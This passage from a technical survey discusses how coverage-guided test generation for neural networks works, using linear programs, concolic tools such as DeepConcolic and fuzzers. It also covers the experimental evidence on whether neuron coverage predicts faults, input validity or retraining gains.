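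Keeping the earlier states makes the problem linear, but an infeasible program then proves less. Suppose the tester starts from (0.2, 0.8), where only h2 is on, and wants a positive output. With this hidden pattern, the output is x1 − x2, which is negative whenever h2 is on, so the program has no solution. But (0.8, 0.2) gives a positive output with a different hidden pattern. An infeasible program therefore proves that a neuron is unreachable only if the neuron is in the first hidden layer, where there are no earlier states to keep. For deeper neurons, a proof has to rule out every pattern in the earlier layers.

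### Coverage and faults on ten digit classifiers

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* reports results from using linear programs to generate test inputs for ten fully connected MNIST classifiers, each with three to five hidden layers, 152 to 378 hidden neurons, and at least 97% accuracy. The table gives the range across the networks. The last column is the share of generated test pairs in which a small change to the image altered the label.

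| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

Sign-sign coverage was lowest on three of the networks with five hidden layers, and pairs were generally harder to cover in deeper layers. The uncovered pairs may be unreachable, or reachable only from activation patterns that none of the starting images had.

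The experiment is good evidence that a solver can reach demanding targets on networks of this size. It is weaker evidence about faults, because it lacked a comparison with images altered by the same amount without a coverage target. The program also looks for the smallest change that reaches its target, which alone may favour adversarial examples over larger distortions.

Each call to the solver took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on a laptop, for programs with roughly 860 to 1,160 variables, 784 of which are the pixels. The total time is long mainly because there are so many calls. The network with 378 hidden neurons has about 23,600 pairs, not counting those that involve pixels, so one call for each would take almost five hours. A pair may need several calls if the first starting image has no solution. Testing only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision neuron gave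 similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples, and it reduces the number of pairs to test in this network to about 3,100.

### Alternating concrete runs and solving

A solver call is expensive compared with running the network, so it helps to start from a test that nearly reaches the target. Concolic testing, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", uses ordinary runs to find such a test and then solves for a new input. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, brought this technique from software testing to neural networks with a tool called DeepConcolic. For neuron coverage, it works as follows:

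1. Run the current tests and cross off the neurons they activate.
2. Among the remaining neurons, find the one that comes closest to switching on in any test. A scaling factor for each layer makes the values comparable.
3. Solve for an input near that test that activates the neuron.
4. Keep the input if it is close enough to an image with a known label. Otherwise try again, and give up on the neuron when its budget runs out.

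After the run, an input counts as adversarial if the network labels it differently from the nearest known image.

On the small network, the loop starts with the tests (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4). The neuron closest to switching on is h3, whose sum at (0.9, 0.4) is −0.2. Solving from there with the same margin as before gives (1, 0.52). The next target is h2, and solving from the new test gives (0.75, 0.77), where the output is 0. The two solver calls raise neuron coverage from 1/3 to 100%, and the outputs for both new tests are correct. The second new test lies exactly on the edge of the faulty region because the solver stops as soon as it meets its target.

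Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore, starting each tool from a single image. DeepConcolic covered 97.6% of the neurons in an MNIST classifier and 85.0% in a CIFAR-10 classifier when it minimised the largest pixel change. DeepXplore covered at most 82.7% and 83.3%, respectively. But DeepXplore finished within seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours, so the comparison doesn't show which tool covers more in the same time.

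The share of adversarial examples varied widely with the criterion and the network:

| DeepConcolic's criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| Sign-sign | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

Sign-sign coverage is stronger than neuron coverage, but here it produced the smaller share on both networks. Its 0.02% on MNIST is also far below the 5.8–18.9% on the ten classifiers above. The networks differed, and DeepConcolic tested only a subset of the neurons for this criterion and started from 1,000 images instead of one. Because the set-ups varied so much, these shares are weak evidence of which criterion finds more faults.

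The paper also sets targets for how sharply a network responds to small input changes, measured as the change in the network's values divided by the change in the input. For one MNIST image, a million random pairs of inputs reached a ratio of at most 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38 using a step-by-step search instead of a linear program. Comparing with random sampling is a fairer test of guidance than comparing with DeepXplore, although it measures sensitivity rather than faults.

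### Larger networks

Each linear program handles one combination of states of the earlier neurons, and each additional neuron can double the number of combinations. Sun and colleagues note that deciding whether any test set can meet a given coverage requirement is NP-complete, so the worst case is slow, as it is in formal verification.

Mixed-integer programming avoids listing the combinations one by one. It adds a yes/no variable for each ReLU, so the solver can choose the states itself and, if it finishes, prove that a target is unreachable under any pattern. However, it may not finish on deep networks. In *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025), an existing tool of this kind ran out of memory or exceeded 300 seconds on networks deeper than six layers of 128 neurons. The paper's own method separates the network from the rest of the problem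 and handled 64 layers of 512 neurons in under 90 seconds. It was tested on optimisation problems with a network among the constraints, not on test generation. It also converged in only 40% of runs on the smallest network, so a failure to converge would not prove that a target is unreachable.

The usual way to scale test generation to larger networks has been to drop the solver. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* uses gradient search instead for its CIFAR-10 classifier and for VGG-16, though this search cannot prove a target unreachable. Sign-sign coverage exceeded 90% on the CIFAR-10 classifier. On VGG-16, the search targets groups of neurons rather than single ones, and between 10.5% and 14.6% of the tests were adversarial. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021), a follow-up to DeepConcolic, targets hidden features instead of single neurons,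 but reports that approximations in the symbolic step may keep the generator from converging.

Another way to scale is to keep almost all of the input fixed. In *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the solver change one number in each image. They tested three small transformers (networks that weigh parts of the input against each other), ResNet-18, and VGG-16, which has about 15 million weights. Within 900 seconds per image, their tool changed the predicted label in 300 of 500 cases. A search that used only the networks' outputs did so in 75. On one of the transformers, setting the same pixel to random values worked in just 1–5% of cases, so the solver did contribute.

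The tool searches for inputs that change the predicted label rather than inputs that increase coverage. It prioritizes branches whose neurons influence the current prediction and penalizes long chains of constraints. On the same transformer, this order succeeded on 60 of 100 images, compared with 56 when the tool took branches in the order it found them, and it halved the median time. Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty, since using only the penalty also gave 60 successes, while using only influence gave 40. The reported times don't include calculating influence. A changed label is not always a fault, because the experiment included images that the networks had already misclassified.

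### Other activation functions

The activation functions sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves, so fixing a neuron's state doesn't make its output linear. Yu, Chi and Chen (2024) get around this in *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis* by testing the Python code that computes the network. Their version of tanh contains if-statements that check, for instance, whether the input equals 0 or is at least 3. Each check creates a branch, and the solver can search for an input that takes it.

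Their example is a small recurrent network, which processes its input in steps. One of its inputs is −0.8, and replacing that value with an unknown x makes one neuron's sum 1.028 + 0.1x. The solver sets this sum to 0, which requires x = −10.28, and the predicted class stays the same. The branch exists only because of how someone programmed tanh, and another implementation might not have it. Guo and colleagues make the related, more general objection that, without written branches, it is unclear what the symbolic constraints in concolic testing should represent.

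Transformers add another obstacle because their attention step uses exponentials that the solver cannot handle. Hong and colleagues replace the exponentials with constants equal to their current values and use the solver only for the comparisons around them. They then run the original network on every solution, which rules out false reports of changed labels. But the original problem may have a solution even if the solver finds none for the simplified version.

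### Solutions that mean nothing

A solver satisfies just the constraints it is given, and nobody has a set of linear constraints for "looks like a handwritten 7". Limits on pixel changes are only a substitute for such constraints, as they are in fuzzing.

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked DeepConcolic's inputs with a network trained to recognise whether an image resembles the training data. They set the network's cut-off using images from an unrelated dataset, such as clothing for the digit classifiers. In tests on eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers, the network classified every DeepConcolic input as invalid. The same inputs had covered between 44% and 72% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.25, so the problem was not visible in the coverage figures.

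This result does not cover inputs from the linear program, because Dola and colleagues ran DeepConcolic with a different optimisation method. Their validity check may also be stricter than a person would be. It rejected 36–46% of DLFuzz's images on three of the digit classifiers, although DLFuzz's developers had found no changed content in their own manual check.

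## Experiments that change the coverage objective and count the faults

Most comparisons between generators changed several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the coverage objective. A more direct experiment keeps the generator the same, varies the weight of the coverage objective, and counts the faults. Pei and colleagues did this on a small scale with DeepXplore, which found 12% fewer disagreements with its coverage term on. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) did it with 2,095 test sets in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Their results support only part of their conclusion that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions.

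### A coverage term for existing attacks

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two common attacks, neither of which takes coverage into account. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) tries to maximize the network's error within a fixed limit on how far any pixel may change.

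The added term evens out the activations within a layer, so that quiet neurons become more active and pass the threshold. With this term, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises:

α · (attack loss) + (largest pixel change) + λ · (unevenness, summed over the chosen layers)

The attack loss falls as the network moves away from the correct answer. Unevenness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a layer's activations and a uniform distribution. If the layer has n neurons and p_i is neuron i's share of the total activation, then:

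unevenness = sum of p_i · log(n · p_i) over all neurons i

This is 0 if all neurons are equally active and log n if one neuron accounts for all the activation. When λ = 0, the attack is the same as the original attack.

Each test set started from 100 images, with every class equally represented. The networks were four digit classifiers, two classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, and two driving networks. The experiment varied λ, the layer the term acted on, and the attacks' own settings.

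Coverage usually rose, but the amount varied widely. At a threshold of 0.2, it rose on average from 16.8% to about 26% for one digit classifier, but only from 26.9% to 28% for ResNet-56. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage of one driving network fell by about a sixth. These figures compare the altered images with the originals, so they include the effect of the attack itself.

### Fewer successful attacks

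Harel-Canada and colleagues measured defect detection as the share of altered images that the network got wrong. For the driving networks, they divided the steering range into 25 intervals and counted a prediction in the wrong interval as an error.

| Weight of the coverage term (λ) | Average share of wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
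| 100,000 | 35% |

The term clearly hindered the attacks, but higher coverage may not be the reason. Any added objective competes with the attack for the same small pixel changes. A control with a term of equal weight that pushed the activations toward an arbitrary pattern could have distinguished the two explanations.

The correlations between coverage and the share of wrong outputs suggest that competition was the main cause. If coverage itself made attacks fail, test sets with higher coverage should consistently have had fewer wrong outputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated the correlation for each of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. It was negative in 33 combinations and positive in 23, and the other eight had none. Averaged over the networks, it was −0.38 for the Carlini-Wagner attack at threshold 0, but between −0.08 and 0.10 for every other pairing of attack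 and threshold. On ResNet-56, test sets with higher coverage had more wrong outputs, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.59 at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. However, each correlation pools test sets with different attack settings, which could hide a modest effect of coverage.

Only two of the 64 correlations were positive and strong (at least 0.7). This is good evidence against treating neuron coverage as a sign of an effective test set, but it isn't evidence that coverage is harmful. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe the result as "a lack of correlation, not causation" and say they don't consider neuron coverage useless.

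In the small network, evening out the activations can remove a fault. The input (0.8, 0.9) gives h2 = 0.1 and h3 = 0.2, and the output of 0.1 is wrong. Lowering x1 to 0.75 changes both activations to 0.15 and the output to 0, which is correct. At a threshold of 0.12, the altered input covers two neurons instead of one but no longer reveals the fault.

The term also differs from the searches in DeepXplore and the fuzzers because it acts on each image separately, without a record of what other images have covered. It can therefore make all 100 images activate the same neurons, which adds nothing to the set's coverage after the first image.

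### Naturalness and balance

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured naturalness with two scores that rely on an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The Inception Score is high if the classifier classifies each image with high confidence and the set contains many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the classifier's internal features on the altered and original images, and a lower distance means the two sets are more alike. Both scores suit photographs, so the researchers left the digits out of the experiment.

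Higher coverage was associated with images that were less natural in 44 of 64 correlations, 20 for the Inception Score and 24 for the distance. The association was strongest for the two driving networks under PGD, where the correlation between coverage and distance reached 0.97 and 0.96. But more than half of the PGD results were not statistically significant, and in eight correlations with the distance, higher coverage was associated with more natural images.

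Of the three conclusions, the loss of naturalness has the most consistent support, though again the cause may be the term rather than the coverage. The Carlini-Wagner attack gives the penalty for large pixel changes a fixed weight, so raising λ makes that penalty relatively less important and allows the attack to distort the image more.

The third measure is how evenly the network's predictions spread over the classes. If P(c) is the share of predictions for class c, then:

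evenness = −(sum of P(c) · log P(c) over all classes) / log(number of classes)

An evenness of 1 means that every class is predicted equally often, and 0 means that all predictions are the same. The correlation between coverage and evenness was negative in only 21 of 64 combinations, and the average over the networks was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold. On the whole, test sets with higher coverage did not have more biased predictions. But evenness is hard to interpret here because the images started out balanced, so an attack that fails leaves the predictions balanced too.

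The evidence for bias comes from a separate experiment on one digit classifier, with 30 images of each digit. After the search had raised coverage by about 40%, 45% of the predictions were "8". Images of an 8 tend to activate more of this network's neurons than other digits do, so changing other digits until the network classifies them as 8s is an easy way to raise coverage. This is a weakness of the objective, although an experiment on one network can't show how common it is.

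### How far the result extends

Harel-Canada and colleagues measured only neuron coverage with a fixed threshold. Their term pulls activations toward the layer's average, so it is poorly suited to reaching the extreme values that boundary coverage requires. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about boundary coverage, or about criteria based on rankings and combinations.

They also argue against neuron coverage without relying on the experiment. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image with both covers both neurons, so the search isn't rewarded for producing an image with only one of them. This objection applies to counting neurons separately, since pair coverage would require all four on/off configurations of the two neurons.

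The faults were all errors on slightly altered images. The original case for coverage concerned rare inputs, such as the clown that a network mistakes for a car, and small pixel changes to an ordinary face won't produce such an input. The share of wrong outputs also doesn't measure how many different faults a test set reveals. In experiments with ADAPT, Lee and colleagues found that coverage was more closely related to the variety of wrong labels than to the number of adversarial examples.

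To check other generators, Harel-Canada and colleagues analysed test sets from the public versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest. Coverage had no strong positive correlation with any of the three qualities for DeepXplore, and for DeepTest it had one only with evenness. Many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original labels. A wrong steering angle on a white image is not a fault, because nobody could choose an angle from it.

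### Judging whether an input is valid

The white images are an extreme case of a common problem. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola (2023) used a variational autoencoder (VAE) to measure how often three generators produce invalid inputs. A VAE is a pair of networks, one that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and one that rebuilds the image from the list. The VAE learns from the classifier's training data, so it rebuilds similar images well and other images badly. An input counts as invalid if the VAE gives it too low a probability of being rebuilt.

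On average, 42% of the tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic were invalid by this measure. For DeepXplore, the share depended heavily on the kind of image change allowed. Covering one rectangle made over 90% of the digit tests invalid, while scattering small black patches made less than 1% invalid, probably because MNIST digits are white on a black background. Changing the brightness made 94% and 63% of the tests invalid on two digit classifiers and less than 1% on the other two.

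The 42% figure depends on the choice of validity check. Dola repeated the analysis with PixelCNN++, a different kind of network that also estimates how typical an image is. PixelCNN++ rejected everything from DeepConcolic and every digit test from DLFuzz, although the VAE had accepted most of the DLFuzz digit tests.

The VAE distinguished digits from clothing with error rates below 2%, but deciding whether an altered digit still has a meaning is much harder. The method also fails on some datasets. A VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can rate pictures of house numbers as highly typical, so Dola chose datasets without this problem.

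A strict validity check could also conflict with the purpose of coverage by discarding the inputs that a tester most wants to find. A low score means that the training data contained few similar images, so a rare but meaningful input such as the clown could also score low.

### Invalid inputs and coverage figures

In ordinary software, an invalid input mostly runs error-checking code, so its coverage is easy to separate from that of valid inputs. A neural network has no such division, and valid and invalid inputs activate many of the same neurons. In an example from Dola and colleagues, the first 100 valid tests that DeepXplore generated for LeNet-1 covered 69.2% of the network's 52 neurons. Adding the first 100 invalid tests raised coverage to 80.8%, or six more neurons. With DLFuzz's tests, the invalid inputs added no coverage. Another 100 valid tests might also have reached some of the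 six neurons, but the example doesn't include that comparison.

Across eight classifiers, three generators and four criteria, the invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones in 72% of cases. A third of the cases come from DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare, and excluding them lowers the share to just under 60%. The comparison also used unequal numbers of valid and invalid tests, and a larger set tends to cover more. Even so, none of the four criteria (neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage) reliably separated valid tests from invalid ones.

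### Confining the search to valid inputs

Dola then added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the gradient also moved each image toward the training data. The baseline was the original DeepXplore, with the same check applied to its results. Both versions used the same 200 seeds per dataset and took at most 30 steps per seed. The table shows the number of valid tests on which the networks disagreed, and the time taken.

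| Networks | Original search, then check | Validity in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Four digit classifiers | 36 tests in 350 minutes | 191 tests in 286 minutes |
| Four house-number classifiers | 85 tests in 332 minutes | 141 tests in 429 minutes |

Checking validity during the search was clearly more productive than discarding invalid tests afterwards. The gain was smaller on the house-number classifiers, where the search also took longer. Dola tuned the weight of the new term but kept the other weights fixed, which may have slightly favoured the new version.

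The main weakness is that the same VAE guided the search and judged the results. A search can improve its score without making the image more recognisable, and no people checked the images. Neuron coverage was about as high as in the original search, or higher, on all eight networks, as one would expect from more valid tests. Both versions of the search kept the coverage term, so the experiment doesn't show whether coverage helps once the inputs are valid.

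### Unnatural inputs and security

An unnatural input can still matter if someone might send it on purpose. An attacker trying to get past a malware filter doesn't care whether the file looks typical, so a validity check based on typical files could hide the weakness. Dola and colleagues treat the search for vulnerabilities as a different line of research from coverage-guided testing, which also measures how thoroughly the tests have exercised the network.

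The security argument applies only if the network has a required behaviour for the unnatural input. A malicious file is still malicious however strange it looks, so a filter should catch it. A classifier that must output a digit from 0 to 9 has no correct answer for a white image. The attacker must also be able to deliver the input, which is harder if the network receives images directly from a camera than if it accepts uploaded files.

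Even where the argument applies, it supports testing unnatural inputs but not using coverage to choose them. In the experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, the attacks succeeded most often without the coverage term.

### Guidance from outputs in neurostimulation

For some systems, engineers can specify which outputs are unsafe regardless of the input. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, tested networks for visual prostheses, which turn a camera image into electrical pulses for electrodes in the retina or the brain. The oracle was a set of limits on the charge at each electrode, the total current and the number of active electrodes. The pulses also had to be physically possible. For example, if an electrode fires 100 times per second, each pulse must fit within 10 milliseconds, so it cannot have two phases of 6 milliseconds each.

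They used a coverage-guided fuzzer that recorded every violation, whether or not it kept the image. Downing and colleagues compared five neuron criteria with six new criteria based on inputs, outputs or violations. They also ran four baselines without coverage:

- alter only the original seeds
- add every altered image to the seeds
- use completely random images
- keep altering the seed with the most violations

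The two best criteria both divide a range into sections, as k-multisection coverage does for neurons. One divides the range of each output value, and the other divides the ratio between a quantity and its safety limit. With the ratio, an image that raises the total current from 60% to 80% of the limit can cover a new section without exceeding the limit, which gives the search intermediate targets on the way to a violation.

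On both the retinal and the cortical networks, these two criteria scored higher than the neuron criteria and the random baselines on a measure combining the number and variety of violations. Repeatedly altering the worst seed found far more violations, but they varied very little. Downing and colleagues left that baseline out of their comparison charts as an outlier. The ranking therefore depends on how much a tester values variety.

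The comparison is fairer than most because all the coverage criteria used the same image changes and safety limits, and six sets of seeds reduced the influence of any one starting point. Every strategy ran for the same amount of time, so a criterion that took longer to calculate got fewer tests.

However, Downing and colleagues tuned the new criteria in short pilot runs but took the settings for the neuron criteria from earlier work on other networks. Thresholds chosen for one network can work badly on another. The variety score may also favor the two best criteria, because part of it measures how violations differ across electrodes, which is close to what those criteria reward. The results are good evidence that output guidance suits a search for unsafe outputs, but weaker evidence about how well neuron coverage could do with equal tuning.

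### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Both versions of a generator should start from the same seed images, because some images are already close to an error. Repeating the comparison with several sets of seeds shows whether a difference between the versions depends on the seeds.

Both versions need to be allowed the same kinds and sizes of change to the input. Giving them the same list of image changes is not enough if one version applies them repeatedly and the other applies each only once. The same problem arises if the coverage term weakens the penalty on large changes, as in the modified Carlini-Wagner attack.

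The **budget** should be time or computation rather than the number of tests. In the small network, inputs that activate h3 reveal faults eight times as often as random ones, but this advantage disappears if finding each such input takes eight times as long. The budget should include any preparation, such as recording activation ranges or tuning the settings.

Both versions also need the same **oracle** and the same validity check. The experimenter should apply both to every input the network processed, because counting faults only among the inputs a fuzzer kept puts versions with strict keep rules at a disadvantage. Near-duplicates also need the same treatment in both versions. Otherwise, the version that repeats a single fault most often will appear better.

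Switching coverage guidance off can still change other parts of the search. If the fuzzer also stops keeping altered images, it can no longer alter them further. One way to avoid this is to use a control that keeps altered images at random, at the same rate as the guided version. Any remaining difference in the number of faults found would then come from which images coverage selected.

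## Correlation and retraining studies on image classifiers

If test sets with higher coverage revealed more faults, testers could use coverage to compare test sets without labeling any outputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues found little evidence that higher neuron coverage reveals more faults, but they generated all their test sets using attacks with an added coverage term. Other researchers built test sets from ordinary and altered images and checked whether those with higher coverage produced more wrong outputs. Other studies retrained networks on generated inputs to see whether the networks improved.

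### How test-set size creates a correlation

Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and also contain more faults, so the two rise together even if coverage has no influence on faults. Suppose a criterion has ten targets and each input reaches one of them at random. One input in ten gives a wrong output, whichever target it reaches. The averages are then:

| Inputs in the test set | Coverage | Wrong outputs | Share of outputs that are wrong |
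|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.5 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 2 | 10% |
| 40 | 99% | 4 | 10% |

Among test sets of the same size, those with higher coverage would not contain more faults, but pooling these test sets across sizes would make coverage appear to predict the number of faults.

Some early evidence for coverage, including the *DeepGauge* experiment that added 10,000 adversarial examples to 10,000 ordinary digits, lacked a comparison with adding the same number of ordinary images. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison on ResNet-20. An initial set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%. In this case, the whole increase from the adversarial images could have come from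 having more images.

Coverage under stricter criteria also rises as the test set grows. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the sign-sign family of criteria on sets of 100 to 6,400 digit images. Sign-value coverage of LeNet-1 rose from 21.2% to 63.5%, and sign-sign coverage of LeNet-5 rose from 1.9% to 11.9%.

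In the same study, Li and colleagues compared networks of different depths and reported that neuron coverage declines with depth. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage of the CIFAR-10 classifiers falls from 75% for ResNet-18 to 59% for ResNet-50, but coverage of the three LeNets rises with depth. The researchers did not count faults or measure robustness, so a tester can use their figures only as a warning against comparing coverage between networks.

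### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues compared only test sets with the same number of inputs, to remove the effect of size. Their study later appeared in a journal as *Revisiting deep neural network test coverage from the test effectiveness perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The results below are from the 2020 version.

The experiment used nine pairs of a network and a dataset. Six were image classifiers, from LeNet-5 on MNIST to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, two were steering networks, and one recognised spoken words. For each pair, the researchers built test sets as follows:

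1. Run an attack on the test data to get as many altered inputs as there are originals.
2. Choose a random share between 0 and 1.
3. Draw that share of the test set from the original inputs and the rest from the altered ones.
4. Repeat until there are 500 test sets of 100 inputs, 500 of 500, and 500 of 1,000.

They used four attacks on the image classifiers, two kinds of image change on the steering networks and one attack on the speech network, for a total of 29 combinations of network and alteration. For each combination, they calculated the Spearman correlation between a test set's coverage and its share of altered inputs. The correlation is 1 if the test set with higher coverage always has the larger share, −1 if it always has the smaller share, and about 0 if there is no such tendency. They called a correlation below 0.4 weak. The table counts the combinations whose correlation reached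 0.4 in either direction, using test sets of 1,000 inputs.

| Criterion | Correlation of 0.4 or more | Correlation of −0.4 or less | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| Top-3 neuron coverage | 2 | 8 | 29 |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 3 | 1 | 29 |
| Strong neuron activation | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 13 | 0 | 29 |
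| Distance-based surprise | 5 | 5 | 25 |

None of the five criteria that count neurons or their ranges did well, and three of them had clearly negative correlations more often than clearly positive ones. The smaller test sets led to the same conclusions. In a separate trial of sign-sign coverage on one CIFAR-10 classifier and one attack, the correlation was −0.54.

Because some altered inputs don't cause a wrong output, Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation using the share that do. Most correlations barely changed. One exception was ResNet-50 under the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the correlation for k-multisection coverage rose from 0.24 to 0.66.

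Some negative correlations were nearly perfect. For one steering network, the number of partly blocked camera images in a test set had a correlation of −0.99 with k-multisection coverage but 0.81 with strong activation coverage. The definitions of the two criteria may explain the difference. If blocking part of an image pushes a neuron beyond its training range, the image reaches one of that neuron's corners but none of its sections. Whether coverage rises with the number of altered images may therefore depend on which part of the range the criterion counts.

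The correlation also depends on the attack used to alter the images. On ResNet-20, strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of altered images when these came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's error. For the other three attacks, the correlation was at most 0.14. Chen and colleagues explain that those attacks are designed to keep the change small, while FGSM is not, so its images more easily push neurons to extreme values. Some may no longer be relevant to the task. A criterion that responds mainly to such images could be measuring how far they are from the originals rather than how many faults they reveal.

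Likelihood-based surprise was the most successful criterion, with clear positive correlations on five of the nine networks. It did poorly on the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 classifiers, which are only 65–71% accurate. The researchers attribute this to the criterion's reliance on the predicted class, which is often wrong on these datasets.

Its success also depended on the upper bound of the surprise scale. Chen and colleagues had set the bound at the highest surprise value of any test input. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs, the correlation under FGSM fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5, and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. Apparently a few extreme inputs had produced most of the effect. In practice, a tester would want to exclude some extreme inputs as irrelevant, but nobody has a rule for where to set the bound.

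### Test sets of ordinary inputs

Coverage was originally meant to help with rare, unaltered inputs, so Chen and colleagues also built test sets from unaltered inputs alone and compared each set's coverage with its share of wrong outputs. None of the 61 correlations reached 0.4. Of these, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weak and positive, and 3 were negative.

This is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because the test sets had such similar error rates. LeNet-5 gets 1.3% of the MNIST test images wrong, so a random set of 1,000 usually contains 13 errors, give or take 4. The researchers attribute the weak correlations to having too few errors, but the share of errors also varies little for VGG-19, which gets 35% of the ImageNet photographs wrong and usually makes within 15 of 353 errors per set. With so little variation, even a useful criterion might show only a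 weak correlation. A better test would compare unaltered test sets that differ widely in their error rates, for instance because they come from different sources.

The study also counts every wrong output equally. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether different errors came from the same defect, which would have taken extensive manual work. The study therefore does not rule out the link that Lee and colleagues found between coverage and the variety of wrong labels.

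A later journal article, *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025), is more favourable. It found through correlation analysis that some of the common metrics are useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is, but a separate stability analysis found that the metrics were not robust enough. Comprehensiveness is different from the ability to reveal faults, so the article does not directly contradict the earlier study.

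### Revealing a fault and repairing it

Retraining studies add generated inputs, with correct labels, to the training data and check whether the network becomes more accurate or more robust. A network's robustness is usually measured by how often its answer remains correct when someone alters the input. This differs from a test set's ability to reveal faults, which is measured on a network that stays the same.

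The small network shows why the two can differ. The input (0.8, 0.9) reveals its fault, because the output is 0.1 although x2 is larger than x1. Suppose a developer corrects this output to −0.1 by changing the output weights of h2 and h3 in proportion to their activations, as a gradient step would. The output formula becomes h1 − 1.4·h2 + 0.2·h3. The network then gets 1/128 of inputs wrong instead of 1/32, but its output for (1, 1) is still positive, which is wrong.

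The test revealed the fault to the developer, but retraining on the test repaired only part of the faulty region. Had retraining repaired nothing, the test would have been just as good at revealing the fault. Conversely, a set of inputs that reveals few faults may be good training data, for instance because it contains a kind of image that the original data lacked.

### DeepXplore's retraining result

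Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 on the 60,000 MNIST training images. They then added 100 images generated by DeepXplore on which several networks disagreed, and trained for five more passes through the data. They labeled each added image with the networks' majority answer instead of by hand. For comparison, they repeated the retraining with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial examples.

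Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more with DeepXplore's images than with the other two kinds. The often quoted 3% is therefore a lead over other ways of adding 100 images, not the gain over the original network. That lead is surprisingly large, because these networks already classified more than 98% of the test images correctly, which left less than two percentage points to gain. A three-point lead would be possible only if the other images lowered accuracy, or if accuracy was measured on harder images or with less fully trained networks.

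The comparison also does not isolate the effect of coverage. A randomly selected digit is usually one the network already classifies correctly, so training on it changes little, whereas at least one network misclassifies each of DeepXplore's images. The right baseline would have been images from a DeepXplore search with the coverage term switched off. Pei and colleagues ran such a search, but only to compare coverage, disagreements and distance from the seeds.

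### Retraining on images that raise coverage

Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, examined whether networks improve as the coverage of their training data rises. This is a different study from the one led by Ming Yan. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated it after asking its first author for details, and they describe the procedure as follows:

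1. Divide the training data into several parts.
2. Alter the images in the first part at random with the fuzzer DeepHunter.
3. Add an altered image to the training data if the network misclassifies it and it raises coverage.
4. Continue with the next part, so that each new training set contains the previous one.
5. Retrain the original network separately on each of these training sets, and measure its quality.

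The quality measures included the share of adversarial examples that the network got wrong, its confidence in those wrong answers, and how large and visible the alterations were. Shenao Yan and colleagues found that quality did not consistently improve as coverage increased. Yang and colleagues confirmed this on four datasets, including satellite images with a higher resolution than the original study's digits and photographs.

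They report that no quality measure changed in a single direction as coverage rose. This is a fairly weak claim, since a measure could improve considerably overall and still dip once. Each training set with higher coverage also contained more images, so even a steady improvement would not have shown that coverage caused it.

Yang and colleagues added a better experiment. They collected two groups of altered images that the network misclassified, one of images that raised coverage and one of images that did not. They also made the process more like ordinary software development, where each version is tested and repaired before work on the next one begins. After each round, they tested the latest network instead of the original, so new images had to be misclassified by that network and, in the first group, raise its coverage.

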